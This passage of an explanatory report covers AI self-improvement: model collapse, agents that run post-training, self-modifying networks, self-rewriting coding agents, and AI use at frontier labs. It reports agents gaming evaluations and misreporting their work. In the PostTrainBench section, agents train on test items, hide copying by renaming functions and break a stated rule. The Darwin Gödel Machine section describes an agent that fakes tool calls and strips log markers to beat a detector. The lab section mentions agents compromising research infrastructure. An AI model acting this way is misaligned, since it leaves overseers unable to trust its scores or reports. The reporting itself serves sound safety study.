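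Zweiger and colleagues likewise argue that a model's ability to judge answers limits any method in which it supplies its own reward. The problem is older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, stored as Lisp objects. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

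Many problems in programming, mathematics and games have reliable automatic checks, but nobody has a reliable way to check automatically whether a medical explanation is clear or a historical essay is fair. Self-generated training should therefore work best on tasks with such checks, and progress there may not carry over to tasks without them.

### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own output can also lose things it once knew. Suppose 1 document in a set of 100 mentions a rare bird. A model learns the frequencies perfectly, so each document it writes has a 1% chance of mentioning the bird. It writes 100 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is

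0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one learns of the bird. If the bird appears in two documents by chance, the next model mentions it 2% of the time, which delays the loss but does not prevent it.

| Rounds of training on generated data | Chance that the bird has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Each model in this example learns its data exactly, yet random sampling is still enough to eliminate rare outcomes. Real models also make errors, which the next model learns too.

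Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this process model collapse and demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that data, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

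In the bird example, if the original 100 documents make up half of every training set, at least 0.5% of the set always mentions the bird, so chance can't permanently remove it.

In another 2024 study, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the more realistic case where each round adds generated data to the earlier data. They proved that in linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces old. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value. Their experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. A developer who keeps the original data can therefore avoid the worst of the problem, although the proof doesn't show that adding generated data improves a model.

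Training on a model's filtered answers could make the next model more accurate than the one that produced them. Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers but also 10% of wrong ones. For every 100 answers, the checker accepts 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so the filtered set is 93% correct. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse in two tasks, a mathematical calculation and summarising news.

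Here the outside information comes from the checker instead of real data. But a checker that tests only for correctness doesn't preserve variety. If a model has two ways to solve a problem and uses one of them 1% of the time, repeated sampling can eliminate the rare method even when every accepted answer is right. A correctness check can also miss traits that generated data passes from one model to another, as a later section describes.

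### Agents that run a whole training job

SEAL's model fills in one part of a training process that people designed. A coding agent can also write the rest. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on post-training, the stage that turns a network that only continues text into a useful assistant.

The agent receives a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one test to improve its score on, and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. It can search the web, but gets no training data or starter code. Pairing each of the four base models with each of the seven tests gives 28 separate jobs. The agent is not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the grading software or start from a different model.

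In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test in which the model completes Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. Training hit a time limit after almost six hours, with only 38% of the planned steps completed. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and scored 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in language model usage.

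The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (score of the developers' tuned model − score of the base model),

so a point counts for more on tests where post-training usually adds little. One point on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, counts about three times as much as one on BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

| | Weighted average |
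|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| The developers' own tuned models | 51.1% |

The best agent gained 15.7 points over the base models, but putting a few examples in the prompt (second row) gained 10.6 points without any training. Base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching the format could bring scores to around 30%, and that much higher scores would require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

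Scores have risen quickly since then. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, raised the score of a single base model with 3 to 4 billion weights from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developers' version of that model scored 44.8%. The gap is much smaller than in March, but the March figures are averages over four base models, so the two aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol is also older than GPT-6 Astra, so its result may understate what agents can do now.

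Agents do best on narrow tasks with a clear score. In the November results, the model trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% on BFCL, above the 84.0% of the developers' model, but only 13.6% on creative writing, where the developers' model scored 49.2%. Rank and colleagues had found the same pattern, with one agent bringing Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, Google was building a general assistant, while the agent could sacrifice all the model's other abilities to raise its score on one test.

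Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues used a language model to review each run, and any run that it flagged received the base model's score. The review found several kinds of violation:

- MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times. A comment in its code gave the purpose as "to overfit to GPQA".
- Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and, in one case, changed the function names in a way that hid the copying.
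- Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the developers' tuned version instead.
- GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that the rules prohibited generating data through OpenAI's paid service. Hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. The rule had probably dropped out of the text that the model could still see.

Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general trend is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The automatic reviewer may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that broke no rules.

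An agent in PostTrainBench trains a model much smaller than the one it runs on, so its own weights never change. For the agent to improve itself this way, someone would have to train it to be better at training models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes a step toward this by generating many post-training tasks that an agent can carry out, recording the agent's work, and using the records to train a model to do post-training. Other systems have raised scores by changing only the agent's software, for example by keeping a tree of alternative data sets or separating planning, training and evaluation into distinct steps.

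### Networks that change their weights as they run

In all these methods, training happens separately, before the new weights are used. Some other networks change their weights while they process an input.

Test-time training changes a model's weights with ordinary gradient descent. For an ARC puzzle, software makes extra examples by rotating and flipping the given grids, fine-tunes a temporary adapter on them, and discards the adapter after the model answers the puzzle. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used this method to solve 53% of a public set of ARC puzzles with an 8-billion-weight model. People chose the transformations and settings, whereas SEAL's ARC experiment starts from the same tools and lets the model choose among them.

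In another approach, a network produces the weight updates. Ren and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, trace this approach to designs Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s. In the first, a "slow" network learned by gradient descent to write the "fast" weights of a second network. In 1993 he described a self-referential weight matrix, which combines the two roles in one network that receives its errors or rewards as inputs and learns to modify its own weights.

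Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a modern version in 2022. At each step, the matrix W multiplies the input and produces four things: the network's answer, a key k, a query q and an update rate β. The matrix then changes to

W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ.

The update moves the network's current output for k towards its current output for q. The formula resembles the rule that some Qwen layers use to update their running memory, but here W contains the weights that produce k, q and β.

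The smallest possible case has an input of 1 and a W with four weights, one for each output. (It leaves out the functions that keep k, q and β within fixed ranges in the real network.)

| | Answer | k | q | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| After one step | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| After two steps | 0.62 | 1.25 | 2.49 | 0.12 |

In the first step, every weight grows by 0.1 × (2 − 1) × 1 = 10%. That includes the weight that sets the update rate, so the second step changes the weights by 13% even though the input is the same.

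Gradient descent first has to find starting weights that lead to useful updates. Irie and colleagues trained their network on video games and on many short learning problems, such as recognising new kinds of image from a few examples. It performed about as well as other networks designed for such tasks. The network normally starts each new problem from the same weights, so the changes don't accumulate from one problem to the next.

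SELFWRITE rejects edits that fail on a gate set, but a self-referential matrix applies every change immediately, without testing it, and relies on its earlier training to make the changes good. Schmidhuber worked on this weakness in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications that haven't led to faster reward.

*Nested Learning* introduced Google's Hope network in 2025. Part of Hope builds on Titans, an earlier Google design whose memory is a small network that learns during use. In Hope, the components that produce the keys, values and learning rates for this memory also update themselves as the network processes text.

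The other part is a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different speeds. Over a text of 65,536 tokens, a block that updates every 512 tokens changes 128 times, while one that updates every 8,192 tokens changes 8 times. The fast block can adapt to the current page while the slow one retains information for longer. At sizes up to 1.3 billion weights, Hope predicted text somewhat better than ordinary transformers and Titans. Those models are small by current standards, and better prediction isn't evidence that Hope could keep improving itself indefinitely.

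### The parts of the update rule that people still fix

| System | What the system determines | What people fix |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training statements, or ways to transform examples and training settings | The fine-tuning procedure, the questions that decide the reward, and the outer loop |
| Absolute Zero | Problems and solutions | The three kinds of problem, the Python check, the reward formula and the training algorithm |
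| PostTrainBench agents | Data, training code and settings | The base model, the target test, the time limit and the rules |
| Self-referential weight matrix | The key, query and rate of each update | The update formula, the size of the matrix and the training that finds its starting weights |
| Hope | Keys, values and learning rates, and what each block stores | The form of the updates, the number of blocks, their schedule and the initial training |

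The agents in PostTrainBench have the most freedom because they can write any training algorithm, but they used little of that freedom. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers. Only Claude models added reinforcement learning, always as a second stage and with a published method. The agents spent most of their effort on data and settings.

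The self-updating networks let the weights influence more of the update, but the formula stays the same. *Towards Self-Editing Models*, a blog post by one of SEAL's creators, sets the more ambitious goal of a model that works like a Python script that rewrites its own source file each time it runs. The post explains why gradient descent is a poor fit for this: researchers have shown that a transformer can train another network inside a single forward pass, but that network has to be smaller than the transformer. A model that updates itself this way could change only a small part of itself at each step.

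The post suggests that a model could instead write special tokens that act as instructions to add a new module or change some weights. A separate mechanism would interpret these tokens and carry out the edits. That mechanism would be another fixed part of the system unless the model could rewrite it too.

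## Agents that rewrite their own software

A language model that can write code can also rewrite its own harness, meaning the tools, prompts and control code around it. In systems that do this, the model's weights usually stay the same.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early example in 2023, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It starts with a short program called the improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a program, so STOP runs it on its own source code and scores each new improver by how well it improves other programs. With GPT-4, later improvers did better than the first and used known search methods such as genetic algorithms, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. Zelikman and colleagues didn't consider this full recursive self-improvement,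 because the language model never changed.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent, with tests in place of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each cycle adds at most one agent to an archive:

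1. **Pick a parent.** Software picks an agent from the archive at random. Its chance of selection is proportional to

   1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children has about the same chance as one that solves 20% and has none.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the results of the hidden tests. It then describes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer.
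3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. In one cycle, the parent removed the command that overwrites a whole file and added one that replaces a given piece of text. The new command makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once. The parent also wrote tests for it.
4. **Test the new agent.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
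5. **Store the new agent.** It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The agents can't change the weights, the archive, the rule for picking parents, the instructions to o1 or the tests. Since o1 sees the hidden tests, it could in principle pass the answers to the agents. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

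### What the archive and the rewriting added

The tasks were a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. It had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini to run the agents on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

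| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change weakens every later agent. The archive lets the system return to an older agent or build on a change that doesn't improve results immediately. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

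These scores overstate the gains somewhat, because the system used the same tasks to choose agents. On all the Polyglot exercises, the first agent solved 14.2% and the best one 30.7%, so the gain was nearly a third smaller than on the subset. The full system's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without self-modification and the version without the archive. The best agents also cost more to use than the first one, as would be expected if they make several attempts.

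Some of the improvement was general, though. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set up a separate run of 150 cycles to reduce this behaviour.

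Whenever the agent used a real tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the scoring software counted this as a fake tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the detection of fake calls and tried methods such as deleting fake calls from the text.

Another agent reached a perfect score of 2 after only two changes. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring software had nothing to find even though the model could still invent tool calls.

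The agents cheated more often when they could see the scoring functions. Hiding the functions didn't stop the cheating, because the score depended on a log that the agent's own code produced. No attacker had poisoned the benchmark, and a later section covers that separate danger.

### Better parents and better evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that they will produce better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score and its potential for further improvement often don't match. Their system therefore selects parents based on the combined results of each candidate and all its descendants.

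| | Agent's own result | Descendants' results | Combined | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 0.41 |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 0.59 |

In this made-up example, agent A has the better score, but agent B is the more promising parent. The estimate is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). For each agent, the software draws a random number from a distribution whose average is this estimate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The draws vary more for agents with few results, so those agents still have a chance of being picked.

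Darzi and colleagues, whose experiments with GPT-4o appeared earlier, used a version of this rule as the established method in their comparison. As a simpler alternative, they took the best of 96 edits, all within two steps of the original harness. They also ran the comparison on Polyglot and with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Success rate on reserved Polyglot problems | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
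| Original harness | 22.0% | 57.4% |
| Best of 96 early edits | 24.2% | 60.6% |
| Search guided by descendants | 25.7% | 64.0% |

The early edits produced roughly half of the gain and used about two-thirds of the testing. Long chains of rewrites helped, but much of the benefit came from trying many small changes and keeping the best.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the descendant-based choice of parents and gives the agents more information for writing each change. Earlier systems base a rewrite on one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent its own runs on two different tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring fault from a one-off failure. It can also show the agent how another agent from a different line of descent handled the same task. The agent then works out what the other did differently and adapts its own code, rather than copying the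 other's.

Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, and had the same budget of 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites.

| | First agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents evolved on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
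| SWE-bench Multilingual, agents evolved on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

In the first row, the two systems differ by only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few repeated runs. The difference on Polyglot is much larger. When the researchers removed the comparisons between agents, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6%.

### AIDE² and hidden evaluation

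An agent can raise its score by spending more on each task or by exploiting the score it sees. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites an agent that does research tasks, such as training a model to higher accuracy. Every version of the agent gets the same dollar budget for each task. The agent sees one score while it works, but is graded on separate data that it never sees.

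In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat Weco's.

The first agent put the full history of its attempts into most of its prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent used a short summary, which made a typical prompt about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for further attempts. It also divided its attempts among five strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far.

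The rewrites also seem to have reduced cheating. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small pieces of GPU code, then checked whether the measured gains remained when the code ran inside a real training program. The first agent cheated in 21 of 38 cases, the final agent in 12 and Weco's agent in 15. The drop from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the gap between 12 and 15 is too small to show that the final agent cheats less than Weco's.

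Some of the accepted code did nothing. One new rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice in any test run. Another change fixed a scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired this fault rather than exploiting it. But the repair shows that the agent's code could affect its own hidden grading, and part of the rise in the grade may have come from the repaired script. The results on the other four benchmarks are therefore better evidence of improvement.

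### Whether later agents are better at improving

All these systems produce agents that are better at their tasks, but that alone doesn't make the improvement recursive.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewriting an agent is a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues expected agents that were better at coding to be better at rewriting themselves. Their comparison provides some support for this. The best score on the SWE-bench subset was 50.0% when later agents wrote the changes, compared with 39.0% when the first agent wrote every change. The share of new agents that could still edit code was also higher, at 51.3% compared with 32.5%.

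Even so, 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench didn't require a better editor. Chance could account for some of the other 11, since the paper's only repeated runs are three of the full system on Polyglot. The mismatch reported in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* also casts doubt on whether a higher coding score always means a better editor.

*Hyperagents* more directly tests the ability to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for proposing changes are fixed and suit only coding. When Zhang and colleagues used it to build agents that predict which research papers a conference will accept, the median score was 0.0. Their new system, which can also rewrite those instructions, reached 0.71. A version of the older system that people adapted to the task reached 0.59, and the difference between these last two scores was not statistically significant.

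The transfer test mentioned earlier moved the improvement procedure from paper review and robotics to grading mathematical proofs. The procedure was frozen and given 50 attempts.

| Parts carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| The part that solves tasks | 0.10 |
| The part that makes improvements | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence here that such a system can get better at making improvements. The evolved procedure kept a record of scores and wrote notes on what had worked and what to try next. But the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

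The advantage also became much smaller in a longer test. Over 200 attempts, with the procedure free to keep changing, agents that started with the evolved parts reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61. The difference was not significant. The evolved procedure may therefore speed up early progress without raising the final level.

The main AIDE² run was less recursive than its name suggests. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite, but Weco's human-designed agent did all the rewriting, using Claude Opus 4.7. The agents being improved ran on Gemini 3 Flash. In the notation introduced earlier, the run changed X but not I.

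Srikanth and colleagues tested the recursive step separately. They had the agent from step 47 do the rewriting and compared it with Weco's agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's, but the researchers consider three runs too few for a conclusion.

These results also suggest that the gains were levelling off. Both sets of runs started from the step-47 agent and ended, on average, close to the main run's 0.778, so changing who wrote the rewrites made little difference to the final grade. Longer runs might still produce something new. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving after 80 cycles.

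### New software or a different model

Three of the papers include enough results to compare changing the software with changing the model. Each row of the table uses its own tasks and models, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Tasks | Models | First model, original software | First model, evolved software | Second model, original software | Second model, evolved software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
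| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench subset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, full Polyglot | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2% | 30.7% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, 60 SWE-bench tasks | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3% | 78.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Darzi and colleagues, reserved Polyglot problems | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0% | 28.4% | 57.4% | 65.2% |

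(In the last row, the researchers used their own search method and evolved the software separately for each model. In the other rows, the second model used software that had evolved with the first.)

On Polyglot, switching models raised scores more than rewriting the software did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the original software beat o3-mini with the best evolved software, and the evolved software added only 1.2 points to Claude's score. In Darzi and colleagues' experiment, the new model added 35 points, while the search with GPT-4o added about 6.

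The SWE-bench results suggest the opposite. With the original software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the evolved software it gained 40 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did badly with the original software and gained 30 points with the evolved version. The original software was simple and probably prevented both models from using abilities they already had. For example, a model that has to overwrite a whole file to change one line has many more chances to make a mistake.

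So in some cases a newer model could provide much of the gain by itself, but in others it would need the better software first. Some software improvements also lose their value as models get better, like the harness resets that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed.

### Why code is the easiest part to change

A coding agent already has the skills and tools to change its own software. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite itself with only a command line and a file editor, whereas the 27-billion-weight models that edited their own weights needed specially written functions. Models have also seen a lot of Python in training, but very few explanations of what particular weights do.

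Feedback on a code change is also quick, so an agent can often fix a bug in a new tool before running any larger test. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and about $5 on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini, and neither test required training. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues found that commercial coding agents also mostly update their notes, skills and harnesses, which people can inspect, rather than their weights.

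Software that an agent can easily change isn't necessarily easy to improve. Almost half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could no longer edit code properly. Software that still works can also become hard to understand as changes accumulate, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of their final agent were responsible for its performance.

### The limit set by a fixed model

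A harness controls what the model sees, how many attempts it makes and which answer it submits. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of including a correct answer, which the harness can submit if it can recognise it. If the model's chance is zero, more attempts won't help. The harness would have to make the problem easier, for example by splitting it into steps the model can do or giving the model a tool that does the difficult part.

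*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. If the model, the tools and the sources of feedback stay fixed, a single unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole process, including every rewrite. Rewriting therefore can't let the system solve a problem that no program with those resources could solve. It can still make the system much faster or more reliable, and all the measured gains are of these kinds.

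The limit that a model sets on an agent's score may be far above the agent's starting score. The Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score on Polyglot from 50.8% to more than 93% using the same model throughout. A low score with simple software is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

To go beyond what a fixed model allows, an agent would have to change the model as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents like theirs could rewrite the training code for their own models, but they didn't try it because training such models takes so much computing power.

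## How AI is used to build its successors at the leading laboratories

The leading laboratories can afford to train new models, and their AI agents now help write the training code. This process produces a successor rather than modifying the model that helped write the code.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish. The main exception is a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

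### What the agents do

OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* sorts the work of the company's AI agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and data sets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The agents' output grew in every phase between January and August. In January they mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs.

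Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays a similar case from Anthropic, in which Claude found and fixed the fault in a broken pipeline, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure activity rather than results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that spends eight hours finding a serious bug.

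### Decisions that people still make

According to OpenAI's September report, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens the agents produced. Token counts understate planning, because choosing between two experiments may take one sentence while the code for either takes thousands of tokens. Over the six months before the report, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

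People also decide when to stop training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy while it tightened its controls.

However, the division of labour is changing. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

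Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The index behind this estimate weights tasks by the time people would need for them and relies partly on Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

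### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November report, estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks with nobody stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The results vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to users. Monitoring means watching for known signs of trouble, whereas inference code has to be both correct and fast on specialised hardware.

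The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, which makes the rise hard to interpret. If agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, their overall success rate is 24% when a fifth of the tasks are easy and 45% when half are. Almost the whole rise could therefore come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, without any change in the agents. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, because OpenAI's researchers have been delegating more high-level work over time.

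The grading method also makes the September figures uncertain. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If agents do worse on those tasks, the figures overstate how often they succeed.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The October figures fit the definition of a research intern if it allows for many failed attempts.

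### Why lines of code do not measure research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24.

The 80% figure describes who wrote the code, not who chose what to build or checked that it worked. The eightfold rise is also a poor measure of research. An agent may take 200 lines to do what a person would do in 50, and when code takes less effort to produce, people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code.

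Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under all standard economic models, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that a line of code is as useful and as compact as it was before 2025. In one model, coding and other work matter equally, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Eight times as much code with no change in other work then gives √8 (about 2.8) times the output.

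A reader of Kwa's note raised the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If each project takes four hours of coding and four hours of thinking, even instant coding can only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code would mean that people now write much more of it per project, and the extra code may add little. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accepted his assumptions, and the assumption that the code is equally useful is the hardest to defend.

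### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the progress of the models themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

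The central published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the growth of this score since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The score has risen about 1.9 times as fast in the later period.

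| Analysis | Current rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

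Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to sustain.

A faster rate does not show what caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. These judgments did not come from a controlled experiment, because there is no equivalent of Anthropic working without Claude to use as a comparison.

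Progress can also speed up because people find a better method. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that three of the four measures it studied had accelerated since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a long chain of thought before answering, and they improved about two to three times as fast as others. METR's baseline period includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the choice of start date could affect the estimate. But those models were already well established by October 2025, so they are a weak explanation for a further acceleration after that date.

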